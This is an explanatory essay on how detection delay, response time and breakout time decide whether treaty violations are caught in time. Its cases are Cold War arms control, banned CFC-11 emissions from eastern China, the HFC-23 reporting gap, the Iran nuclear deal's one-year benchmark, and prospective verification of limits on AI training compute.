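# Detection delay and breakout time in nuclear, ozone and AI agreements

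## What it means to detect cheating in time

States that agree to limit a technology usually also agree on ways to check one another's compliance, such as counting missiles from satellites, sending inspectors into enrichment plants, or measuring gases in the air. This is called verification, which the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes as the process one country uses to assess whether another is complying. Under the usual American standard, a treaty is "effectively verifiable" if the United States is confident of detecting militarily significant violations early enough to respond and offset the threat. An agreement can therefore fail even if every violation is detected, because detection may come after the violator already has what it wanted.

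Three intervals decide whether detection comes in time:

- Detection delay (D) runs from the first violation to a finding that other parties accept as good enough to act on.
- Response time (R) runs from that finding until a countermeasure takes effect.
- Breakout time (T) runs from the first violation to a capability that a response can no longer cancel. In nuclear usage, it is the time a state needs to produce enough fissile material (uranium or plutonium fit for a weapon) for one bomb.

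Detection is timely if the detection time (D) plus the response time (R) is shorter than the breakout time (T). Suppose a violator needs 12 months to break out, inspectors need one month to establish the violation, and the other parties need six months to respond. The response takes effect after seven months, with five months to spare. If breakout took only two months, the same inspectors would still catch the violation halfway to breakout, but the response would come five months too late. Better inspectors would not help, because the response alone takes four months longer than breakout.

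### Where the idea comes from

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, worked out much of this while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating over a nuclear test ban. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection is unlikely to deter a violator unless the violator also expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. His article "After Detection—What?" appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* that Iklé thought the debate at the time focused too much on finding violations and too little on what would happen next. A state has little to fear from good inspectors if it expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

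Iklé found most of the possible reactions weak. The pressure of world opinion fades quickly. Economic and political sanctions are hard to sustain, partly because the injured country may not want to put its other policies at risk. Among military responses, Iklé distinguished "restorative" measures, which bring back the situation that existed before the agreement, from punitive ones, which go further. Restorative measures deter poorly because the violator wins if the cheating succeeds and otherwise only ends up where it would have been without a treaty. Punitive measures deter better, but they require the injured country to spend more on defence and to risk a faster arms race. In terms of the three intervals, Iklé worried that R might be very long, or that no response would ever come, in which case no breakout time is long enough.

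Forty years later, Roberts thought the tools had improved, because states had built standing bodies to handle compliance disputes and had learned something about when sanctions work. Roberts also identified a difficulty that Iklé had not foreseen, which is that other governments may not accept the evidence of a violation. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and many allies did not believe the evidence. Roberts adds that other governments may find it more convenient to dispute evidence than to act on it. D therefore has to end with a finding that others accept, which may come many months after an intelligence agency is sure of a violation.

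Timeliness is a formal requirement in nuclear safeguards. Since the early 1970s, states without nuclear weapons have signed a standard agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the international nuclear inspectorate. The agreement's stated objective is the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. A significant quantity is an amount from which the IAEA cannot rule out that a bomb could be made, for example 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. In 1978 the US Congress wrote a similar requirement into law. Before approving certain transfers or reprocessing of nuclear fuel, officials had to consider whether the United States would get "timely warning" of a diversion well before the other state could turn the material into an explosive device.

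The same thinking shaped the American side of START, the talks with the Soviet Union on reducing long-range nuclear weapons. In May 1989 a US interagency group assessed how to verify a treaty. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) summarises the assessment as distinguishing between collecting information, evaluating the strategic significance of cheating, and having timely countermeasures. The time spent on collection and evaluation counts towards D, and a countermeasure prepared in advance shortens R.

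Judging which violations were significant proved contentious. The *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* of June 15, 1989 included a background paper in which National Security Council staff criticised the existing American position, which in effect required detecting virtually any cheating. They argued that this standard would be expensive and would open American facilities to Soviet intelligence, and that some limits would still be unverifiable. They proposed instead to ensure that the United States could detect cheating large enough to give the Soviets an important military advantage, in time to develop a response. They admitted that deciding what counts as large enough would be the hardest part, and worried about seeming to condone small violations.

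In their example, a secret advantage of 500 weapons probably changes little if each side has 10,000, but it could matter a great deal if each has 1,000. T therefore depends on the terms of the agreement as well as on the violator's production capacity. A state that cheats at a fixed pace gains a significant advantage sooner under a treaty with low limits, so deeper cuts require faster detection.

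### Deterring a violation and stopping one

Fetter and Rodionov's *Verifying START* says the usual reasons for verification include deterring cheating, by increasing its drawbacks and reducing its benefits, and detecting significant cheating early enough to protect national security. These two aims need different amounts of monitoring. Inspectors must make cheating unattractive before it begins in order to deter it, but if a violator cheats anyway, they must find the programme while a response can still work.

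A formula from Gan's paper, which models an agreed pause in AI development between two rival countries, makes the difference visible. Suppose that findings of a secret programme arrive at random, at an average rate of m per month. In a very short stretch of time dt, the chance that no finding arrives is 1 − m·dt. Multiplying these chances together over w months gives e^(−mw), so the chance of at least one finding within w months is

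1 − e^(−mw).

The window, w = T − R, is the period in which a finding is still useful. In the opening example it was 12 − 6 = 6 months. With a breakout time of two months there was no window, so the chance of a useful finding was zero however large m was.

Gan assumes a window of 12 months and monitoring that yields about 0.032 findings per month, or one every 31 months on average. Then mw is about 0.38, and the chance of catching the violator in time is 1 − e^(−0.38), or roughly 32%. Although 68% of breakouts would succeed, this is just enough to deter cheating in Gan's model. Gan assigns a country 2.5 units of value for complying, 3.2 for a breakout that nobody answers, and 1.0 if the other side finds out and resumes the race. A secret advance is then worth 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, so the country gains nothing by cheating.

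Keeping the chance of a successful breakout down to 5% would require mw to be about 3, or an average of one finding every four months over a 12-month window. That is nearly eight times as much monitoring. Which standard is right depends on how much one trusts the deterrence calculation, and there are reasons not to rely on it heavily. The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and strategic control behind them. A government that values winning more, or expects the agreement to collapse anyway, might cheat at odds that would deter the country in the model. The constant rate m is also a simplification. Real programmes tend to leave more traces as they grow, so findings tend to come towards the end of the window, when they are least useful.

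### Harm that accumulates and harm that comes at a threshold

How much a delay in detection matters depends on the kind of harm. Emissions do damage roughly in proportion to the amount released. If a factory secretly vents 10,000 tonnes of a banned gas each year, finding it after three years instead of one means an extra 20,000 tonnes reach the atmosphere, but closing the factory still prevents its later emissions. Enforcement does not become pointless on any particular day, so T has no sharp value. The CFC-11 that factories in eastern China emitted in the 2010s did harm of this kind.

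With a nuclear weapon, by contrast, nearly all of the harm arrives at T. A state with 80% of the material for its first weapon has no weapon, and a response at that point can still prevent one. A few weeks later, the same response may mean confronting a nuclear-armed state. Detecting the violation a month earlier can therefore be decisive or make no difference, depending on where that month falls relative to T.

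Some violations lie between the two. In the START example, the hidden weapons accumulate one by one but matter mainly once there are enough to shift the balance. Slow violations like this also lengthen D, because each step is small enough for the parties to argue over whether it is a breach.

### Open dashes and hidden programmes

A state can break out by misusing facilities it has declared to inspectors or by building undeclared ones. Openly misusing declared facilities is fast because the equipment and raw material are already in place, but it is easy to detect. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director-general of the IAEA, estimated in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* that if Iran did not try to hide the violation, the agency would notice within about two weeks at worst, and its governing board would need another week or two to take formal action. If Iran tried to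 hide it, laboratory results from environmental samples would take at least two months, and a second round of samples and explanations would take at least one more. Secret plants are even harder to detect, since inspectors have no routine access to them and may not know where to look.

Heinonen expressed the same test by treating the maximum allowed breakout time as the sum of detection time and action time. The Iran nuclear deal's one-year benchmark was meant to allow time for both.

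A hidden programme usually has a longer T as well. The violator has to build a site, equip it without alerting suppliers or spies, and often work at a smaller scale to avoid detection. The time left to respond after the finding is T − D, so a longer T increases it and a longer D reduces it. Suppose an open dash takes 12 months and inspectors establish it after one, leaving 11 months to respond. A secret plant might take 36 months from the start of construction to produce enough material for a first bomb. If the finding comes in month 32, only four months remain, and a response that takes six months fails even though T was three times as long.

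A violator can also combine the two routes. Heinonen described a case in which Iran would enrich uranium partway at a declared plant and then finish enriching it at a small undeclared site. Starting at the declared plant shortens T, and finishing at the undeclared site keeps D long.

### What an AI agreement would have to watch

Proposals to limit advanced AI mostly focus on compute, meaning the chips and computing work used to train and run AI models. Computing work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Hardware is often measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit matches one Nvidia H100 chip. A training run is the weeks or months of computation that produce a model, which is stored as a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

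Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that a large training run is fairly visible because it needs chips, power and coordination, and that it can produce evidence before the model is finished. That favours a short D. But if inspectors detect the run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, Daley writes, the regime "provides information, not a warning". Shutting down the data centre does not delete the copies. In this respect a trained model resembles the bomb more than the emissions, although what its holder can do with it still depends on the chips available to run it. Compute is also an imperfect measure, because more efficient methods let developers get the same capability from less of it, and some models gain abilities from extra computing when they answer questions, without a new training run.

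As of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits how capable an AI system a state or company may train. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but it sets no ceiling. The Council of Europe's AI convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Talks between the United States and China have not produced a limit either. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington on September 25, 2026, but the summit ended without a binding AI agreement (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"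 dialogue amid AI tensions*). Such a channel might eventually shorten R by giving the two sides somewhere to take an accusation, but it does not limit either side's training runs.

Wider diplomacy has made no more progress. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject, ended in November with a plan for more talks and no firm commitment, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Legal scholars are drafting proposals, and Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that constraints on frontier development could be open to verification and independent audit. No inspectorate has yet had to catch a violation of such a limit, so the values of D, R and T for AI come from models, scenarios and arithmetic, not from a historical record like those for ozone and nuclear agreements.

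## Banned CFC-11 from eastern China, 2012 to 2019

CFC-11 is a synthetic gas that manufacturers once used in aerosol sprays, refrigeration equipment and insulating foam. In the stratosphere, sunlight breaks it apart, releasing chlorine that destroys the ozone shielding the ground from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that every country has joined, required developed countries to stop producing CFC-11 by January 1996 and developing countries, including China, by January 2010. The treaty limits production and consumption, which governments report themselves. It does not limit emissions, because foam made before the ban leaks CFC-11 for decades.

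CFC-11 emissions should have declined steadily after 2010. Instead they began to rise in 2013 and stayed high until 2018, according to *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), which the treaty's scientific panel prepared for the member governments. Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues gave the first public warning. A group led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol then traced part of the rise to eastern China.

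| Date | Event | Time since January 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | The production ban takes effect in developing countries | |
| 2013 | Global emissions start to rise | 0 |
| May 2018 | Montzka's team publishes the first paper | 5 years 4 months |
| 2018 and 2019 | China steps up enforcement and inspections | over 5 years |
| November 2018 | The treaty's members adopt a decision on the emissions | 5 years 10 months |
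| Around the start of 2019 | Global emissions drop towards their earlier level | about 6 years |
| May 2019 | Rigby's team traces emissions to Shandong and Hebei provinces | 6 years 4 months |
| February 2021 | Two papers report the decline | 8 years 1 month |

Detection therefore took a little over five years, and attribution to a region took another year. The excess emissions lasted about six years. Counting from the first paper, the response time (R) was between eight months and a year and a half, depending on when in 2019 emissions are considered back to normal. The detection delay (D) made up more than three-quarters of the total. Rigby told NASA Earth Observatory that everything had happened "over the space of essentially two years", which is fair counting from publication but leaves out the five years before.

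Emissions had already dropped by the time Rigby's team published where they came from. Chinese inspectors could act before then because in 2018 reporters from the *New York Times* and investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found apparent production and use of CFC-11 in China. Rigby and two colleagues recount this in the University of Bristol's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*.

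The starting date is disputable. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *CFC-11*, the treaty's panel of industrial and engineering experts, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), estimated that undisclosed production began around 2007. TEAP puts it at 10,000 to 40,000 tonnes a year up to 2012 and 40,000 to 70,000 from 2013 to 2018. If that is right, producers ignored the 2010 ban from its first day, and D was more than eight years. But TEAP inferred the early production from a model of how quickly old equipment and foam leak, and Chipperfield and colleagues point out that other reasonable assumptions, such as a longer working life for large cooling units, change the model's results substantially. The rise from 2013 is much more secure because it appears in measurements of the air.

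### How scientists detected it

NOAA and a second network, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), measure CFC-11 at remote sites around the world. Far from factories the air is well mixed, so a few stations can represent the whole atmosphere. To get from concentrations to emissions, scientists use a balance. If G is the total mass of CFC-11 in the air and τ is its average lifetime there, then

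emissions = dG/dt + G/τ.

The first term is the yearly change in the total, which is negative while the total is falling. The second is the amount sunlight destroys each year. The lifetime of CFC-11 is about 52 years.

A rough calculation with the figures in Chipperfield and colleagues' report shows how the slowing decline in CFC-11 revealed the new production. One part per trillion (ppt) of CFC-11 in the global atmosphere weighs about 23,000 tonnes. Around 2007 the air held roughly 245 ppt, or 5.7 million tonnes. Sunlight destroyed one fifty-second of that each year, about 110,000 tonnes, but the total fell by only 2.0 ppt a year, or 47,000 tonnes. Emissions must have replaced the other 63,000 tonnes. By 2016 the air held about 230 ppt and sunlight destroyed 103,000 tonnes a year, but the total fell by only 1.1 ppt a year, or 26,000 tonnes. Annual emissions must therefore have risen by 14,000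 tonnes, to about 77,000.

With fuller models, Montzka's team estimated that emissions in 2014–2016 were 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year higher than in 2002–2012. Uncertainties here and below are one standard deviation. The lifetime of CFC-11 is not known precisely, but an error in it shifts the estimates for both periods in the same direction. With a lifetime of 56 years, the rough calculation gives emissions of 55,000 and 70,000 tonnes, and the rise hardly changes.

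The difference in concentration between the hemispheres also pointed to new sources in the north. The northern concentration exceeded the southern by 1.8 ppt in 2012 and by 2.9 ppt in 2014–2017. Air samples from Hawaii suggested that the new emissions came from East Asia, because CFC-11 increasingly appeared together with other industrial gases in air from that region. The samples could not show how large the source was or which country it was in.

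To locate the source, scientists needed measurements from stations close enough to factories to catch their plumes before they dispersed. Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, on a small island in southern Japan, were both in the right place. At Gosan, spikes in CFC-11 grew after 2013, some reaching 50 to 70 ppt above the background. Rigby's team used weather records to work out where the air in each measurement had been and how much a source at each point upwind would have raised the reading. They started from a guessed map of emissions, simulated the spikes it would produce, and adjusted the map until the simulated spikes matched the measured ones as closely as the uncertainties allowed.

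This method relies on simulated winds, which are far less certain than the instrument readings, so four research groups ran separate analyses using two different models of air movement. All four located the increase in eastern China, with the largest part in or around Shandong and Hebei, and found no significant increase in western Japan or Korea. Their average estimate of the increase was 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year, which more than doubled the region's emissions. A later analysis widened the uncertainty to ± 4,000. Other researchers used separate measurements from Taiwan and estimated an increase of 7,000 ± 5,000.

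Rigby's team first calculated that eastern China accounted for 40 to 60% of the global rise. The revised figure is 60 ± 40%, or 20 to 100%. The range is so wide because the share is calculated by dividing one uncertain number by another. It is well established that new emissions came from eastern China, but their share of the global rise remains uncertain.

### Why detection took more than five years

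CFC-11 lasts so long that the atmosphere holds about eighty times as much as is emitted each year. An extra 13,000 tonnes a year changes the global concentration by about 0.6 ppt, or a quarter of one percent. Modern instruments can track a trend that small, but changes in the winds can cause a similar one. Sunlight destroys CFC-11 mainly in the stratosphere, and the exchange of air between the stratosphere and the lower atmosphere varies from year to year. Chipperfield and colleagues report that one regular wind cycle alone typically skews the emissions estimate for a single year by about 6,000 tonnes, and sometimes by 10,000. An excess of 13,000 tonnes in one year is therefore only weak evidence that emissions have risen.

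If the errors in successive years were independent, a three-year average would cut a typical error of 6,000 tonnes to about 3,500, and 13,000 tonnes would stand out clearly. The three years in the first paper were 2014 to 2016, so a confident finding from the global data was probably not available much before the end of 2016, no matter how many people had been looking.

Montzka had presented the uneven decline at two scientific meetings in 2016, under titles that left open whether the cause was "variations in atmospheric transport and/or loss". A researcher at the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) who worked on one of the 2021 papers writes in NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)* that the scientists took time to double-check their results before publishing. They had reason to, because the 2018 paper still put the possible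 contribution of changes in air movement at up to 40 to 60% of the apparent rise. Only the fuller analysis of 2021 made so large a contribution unlikely.

Old foam was another possible explanation. The world's stock of CFC-11 in buildings, equipment and landfills, known as the bank, was probably between 0.9 and 2.3 million tonnes in 2018. It leaks tens of thousands of tonnes a year, and a wave of demolition could have released more. Rigby's team tested this explanation by comparing the emissions with the bank. An earlier study had put the bank for the whole of China at 54,000 tonnes in 2013, while eastern China alone emitted 56,000 ± 7,000 tonnes between 2014 and 2017. Roughly the whole country's bank would have had to escape in four years. Even if the true bank was much larger, its leakage rate would have had to rise about tenfold in five years. The researchers concluded that someone was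 making new CFC-11.

The instruments also could not detect much of the CFC-11 produced, because it stayed in new foam. Only 25 to 45% of the CFC-11 that goes into insulating foam escapes while workers make and install it, so actual production may have been two to four times as large as the excess emissions.

Finally, there were few monitoring stations. A station can usually locate sources only within about 1,000 km, and only if it samples the air often; weekly flask samples are too infrequent. South America, most of Africa and large parts of Asia have no adequate coverage. China had a suitable station at Shangdianzi, near Beijing, but local contamination had left it without usable CFC-11 data since mid-2011, so it missed the whole episode. According to Rigby and colleagues in the University of Bristol article, the puzzle would have remained unsolved if the main sources had been a few hundred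 kilometres further west or south.

### The response

In November 2018 the treaty's members asked their expert panels to investigate. According to the Ozone Secretariat, their decisions also reminded governments of their reporting duties and the need to combat illegal activity. China announced renewed enforcement and inspections, and later introduced new laboratory methods for detecting CFC-11 in products. Global CFC-11 emissions fell from about 70,000 tonnes in 2018 to 52,000 in 2019, a drop of 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes. Eastern China's emissions in 2019 were 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average. In NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*, Montzka said the treaty "appears to have passed" that test.

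Enforcement probably deserves much of the credit for ending the emissions, and the timing is consistent with exposure having led to that enforcement. But producers may already have been cutting back before the first paper appeared, while foam makers used up their stocks. Factories that make CFC-11 usually also produce a related gas, CFC-12, and use carbon tetrachloride as a raw material. Eastern China's emissions of CFC-12 fell sharply after 2016, and its emissions of carbon tetrachloride fell in about 2017, one to two years before the drop in CFC-11. If producers were already cutting back, some of the decline would have happened without any international response. The measurements cannot show how much of the decline was due to enforcement.

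Rigby and colleagues mention that supplies of HCFCs, the first substitutes for CFCs in foam, became restricted in 2013, and that some foam makers may not have wanted to switch to the next generation of chemicals. If that was the motive, as seems likely, the violators were companies breaking Chinese law, and the Chinese government could end the violation by enforcing that law. A government that had ordered the production itself would have had good reason to dispute the wind models and keep inspectors away, and R could have been far longer.

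The treaty's members imposed no penalty on China. Their non-compliance procedure lets them offer help, issue cautions or suspend a country's privileges under the treaty, and in practice they have relied on help and persuasion. A country that expects help has less reason to hide a problem, but this approach also meant that the response was only restorative, in Iklé's sense, and did little at the international level to deter a second attempt. A producer who expected five years of undetected sales might still have considered the business worthwhile.

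### Why the delay was tolerable

The illegal production was large for a banned substance but small compared with earlier production. The Ozone Secretariat puts the total at 320,000 to 700,000 tonnes for 2007 to 2019. The world had made about 10 million tonnes before 2010, so this added 3 to 7%. At the peak in the late 1980s, factories made as much as the illegal total in one or two years.

In models, the delay in ozone recovery is almost proportional to the extra emissions. According to Chipperfield and colleagues, each extra million tonnes of CFC-11 delays the return of global ozone to its 1980 level by about three years, and recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by four to seven. They estimate that emissions in 2012–2019 exceeded expectations by 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes, depending mostly on how fast leakage from old foam should have declined. That implies a delay of 0.4 to 1.3 years globally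 and 0.5 to 3.1 years over the Antarctic. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) gives expected recovery dates of about 2066 for the Antarctic and 2040 for most of the world.

The same conversion can be used to estimate how much slow detection delays recovery. One more year of emissions at 13,000 tonnes above normal delays global recovery by about two weeks. If all the CFC-11 that factories made in such a year, 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes, eventually escaped, the delay would be six to eleven weeks. Finding the violation three years earlier would therefore have brought recovery forward by between six weeks and eight months. Earlier detection would have been worthwhile, but the late response was still useful because the harm was cumulative.

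The treaty could withstand a five-year delay in detecting the violation, but not a fifty-year one. If the violation had never been found and total emissions had stayed at 67,000 tonnes a year from 2017 onwards, ozone-destroying chlorine would have returned to its 1980 level about seven years late over the middle latitudes and about 20 years late over the Antarctic, in 2097 instead of 2076. This scenario somewhat overstates the effect of the violation because it also holds constant the leakage from old foam, which would otherwise decline.

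Permitted emissions may well do more damage than the violation did. Chemical companies can legally make ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other products, and some of these substances escape. Stefan Reimann and colleagues projected in 2026 that such leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years unless governments act, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*.

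### What the response left behind

Closing a factory does not remove the CFC-11 in foam already installed in walls and refrigerators. The Ozone Secretariat estimates that the illegal production added about 300,000 tonnes to the bank of CFC-11 stored in products, an increase of 20%. Other estimates vary widely. Montzka's team put the worldwide amount in new products at 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes, and the regional analysis gives a central estimate of 75,000 tonnes for eastern China alone. Chipperfield and colleagues expect the episode to cause 60,000 to 200,000 tonnes of extra emissions between 2020 and 2060. Governments could reduce these emissions by collecting and destroying old foam, but most of it goes to landfill.

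It is also unclear whether the violation ended completely. Emissions in 2019 matched those of 2008–2012, but they should have been lower because the old bank had been shrinking. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate the remaining excess at between 1,000 and 50,000 tonnes a year. More recently, *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) interprets the continuing fall in CFC-12 emissions as evidence of a successful phase-out. That fall would be surprising if large-scale CFC-11 production had resumed by the usual process, which also makes CFC-12.

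Eastern China accounts for 7,000 of the 13,000 tonnes a year by which global emissions rose, and nobody has traced the remaining 6,000 or so to a country. According to NOAA's summary of the 2022 ozone assessment, scientists found the source region for "at least half" of the unexpected emissions. A NOAA study from the same year, summarised by the Ozone Secretariat, attributed an average of 86% of the rise to Asia and concluded that western and tropical Asia had probably contributed significantly. The untraced emissions appear to have fallen too, since eastern China accounts for only about 60% of the global decline. Some producers outside the monitoring stations' range may have broken the ban for years and stopped without being identified.

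### HFC-23, a mismatch that persists

Efforts to close a second gap between reports and measurements, this one for HFC-23, have been less successful. HFC-23 is a very powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and chemical raw material. The treaty's 2016 Kigali Amendment obliges governments to have factories destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable". The obligation took effect in January 2020, or on ratification for countries that ratified later.

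Reported and measured emissions of HFC-23 agreed closely for twenty years, then diverged in 2015, when a few developing countries began reporting that their factories were destroying much more of the gas. *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the world emitted 14,200 ± 700 tonnes in 2023, which is 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes more than countries' reports imply. Measurements at Gosan imply that eastern China emitted 5,600 ± 700 tonnes, while China reported 900 tonnes for the whole country. That difference makes up about 40% of the global gap. Regional measurements could locate only 43 ± 10% of global emissions.

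Factories may be destroying less HFC-23 than governments report, or there may be a source that nobody has identified. TEAP has looked for one and found nothing large enough to explain the gap. Factories may lawfully generate HFC-23, unlike CFC-11 after 2010, and a phrase like "to the extent practicable" leaves room to argue over how much they may release, so a mismatch is harder to turn into an accusation. Eleven years after the gap opened, D has not ended, because the treaty's members have not agreed on a finding to act on. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they adopted a decision in November 2026 that encourages countries to share measurement-based data voluntarily and asks for more scientific analysis.

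The CFC-11 and HFC-23 cases used much the same instruments, and in both, measurements at Gosan pointed to eastern China. The atmospheric evidence on HFC-23 is arguably stronger, since the gap is several times larger than the reported emissions. The difference in outcome suggests that good measurements shorten D only if the rule is clear enough for everyone to recognise a breach.

### The monitoring network since 2018

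After the CFC-11 episode, the treaty's scientific panel wrote a plan to close gaps in monitoring coverage. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* reports that the panel found existing regional monitoring insufficient. New stations in unmonitored regions would most directly shorten the time needed for attribution. They would do less to speed up the global finding, which depends on averaging out several years of variable winds.

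Progress has been slow. At their meeting in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026, the treaty's members discussed new stations, particularly in the Global South, including who would govern and pay for them, how to share the data, and who would be liable. They acknowledged that the subject was important but could not agree on matters such as operating arrangements for host countries, and they adopted no decision. They also failed to agree on a proposal to strengthen the treaty's institutions, including import and export licensing, data reporting and measures against illegal trade, and will continue talks on it in 2027. They agreed on a $695 million package for 2027–2029 to help developing countries comply.

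The existing network is also shrinking. In September 2026, Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reported a WMO warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing. The full version of the next four-yearly review, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year and will update trends in ozone-depleting gases and HFCs. For now, a factory making CFC-11 upwind of Gosan would probably be detected within a few years, but one in much of Africa or South America could operate without any station being able to locate it.

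## The Iran nuclear deal and its one-year benchmark

The illegal CFC-11 did its damage gradually, so even a late response helped. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran could not count on a late response helping, so they tried to lengthen the breakout time, T. They limited Iran's equipment and uranium so that the country would need at least a year to produce enough material for a first bomb.

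Iran negotiated the deal, formally called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with six powers: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in *Resolution 2231* (2015), and the limits took effect in January 2016.

The most important limits were on enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that fuels a nuclear explosion. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium hexafluoride, a gas. Power plants use uranium enriched to about 3 to 5%, and weapons need about 90%, but the same centrifuges can produce both.

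### What the year measured

Before the deal, Iran's breakout time was two to three months, according to the American summary of the April 2015 framework, quoted by Iran Primer. The framework was to extend that time to at least one year, for at least ten years. In Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*, a former US nuclear security official recalls that the American negotiators had instructions to reach a breakout time of one year and keep it there for a decade or more.

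Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, later wrote that the one-year benchmark was meant to allow time "to generate an international response". The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) quotes him, along with a State Department official who told the service that the figure helped in "explaining the deal and selling it politically". Neither explanation includes an estimate of how long a response would take.

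The one-year benchmark covered only the production of weapons-grade uranium at declared plants. US agencies had long thought that Iran was more likely to use secret ones. The benchmark was also temporary, since breakout time would have started to shrink once the limits on enrichment began to expire in January 2026.

The benchmark also left out the time to build a weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* explains that Iran would have to turn the enriched gas into powder, make a metal core from the powder, assemble the core with the other components and fit the weapon to a missile. When the negotiations ended, US intelligence agencies thought the steps other than producing the material would take Iran about a year. They assumed Iran could do this work while enriching, so their estimate for a complete weapon was also about a year.

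By spring 2022, US officials estimated that Iran could produce the material in as little as one week but would still need about a year for the weapon work. On those estimates, T had fallen by 98% while the time to a complete weapon had hardly changed. Other estimates of the weapon work vary widely. General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, said "several months" in 2023 without explaining his assumptions. A leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 put the time to a bomb at about two years.

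One reason to measure T by the material is that inspectors know where the declared enrichment plants are and can install instruments in them, whereas weapon work can go on in small workshops. The IAEA also has limited legal authority to investigate weapon work that involves no nuclear material, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). Once the material has left a monitored plant, other countries may not know where to direct a response. The material is also the last thing a state needs if it has secretly finished the other components.

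Kelsey Davenport, in the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), warns that treating the point at which Iran has enough material for a bomb as a deadline can encourage a military strike while there is still time for diplomacy. Davenport also doubts that any state would break out to build a single untested bomb. Producing enough material for several would take longer and give inspectors more chances to notice.

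### Calculating breakout time

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). If a plant turns a mass F of feed into a mass P of product and a mass W of waste, then

separative work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f),

where p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each, and V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]. V is zero for an even mixture of uranium-235 and uranium-238, and it grows as the mixture becomes purer in either one.

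One significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. To produce it from natural uranium, a plant whose waste contains 0.35% uranium-235 needs about 6,900 kg of feed and leaves about 6,870 kg of waste. The work required is the product term plus the waste term minus the feed term, or roughly 50 + 38,560 − 33,590, which is about 5,000 separative work units (SWU). Heinonen used the same figure in his Washington Institute fact sheet.

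The deal allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest and least capable model. If each machine does one SWU a year, then

T = 5,000 / (5,060 × 1) = 0.99 years.

The output per centrifuge is uncertain. Heinonen put it at 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. A second Washington Institute publication reports that the United States assumed 0.9 to 1.0 and Iran 0.66. With Iran's figure, the same calculation gives a breakout time of 18 months.

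Starting with low-enriched uranium shortens T because part of the enrichment work is already done. The deal capped Iran's stock at 300 kg of gas enriched to 3.67%. About two-thirds of that weight, or 203 kg, would be uranium, including 7.4 kg of uranium-235. That is less than a third of a significant quantity, but by the formula above, producing the stock would take about 860 SWU. If Iran used the whole stock, it would have about 4,140 SWU left to do, which would take 5,060 machines 9.8 months at one SWU each a year.

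According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, negotiators calculated the 300 kg limit to give a breakout time of one year. My formula is too simple to reproduce that exactly and gives 10 to 11 months with Washington's reported outputs.

 The official year therefore probably includes a month or two for rearranging the machines, or assumes a lower output.

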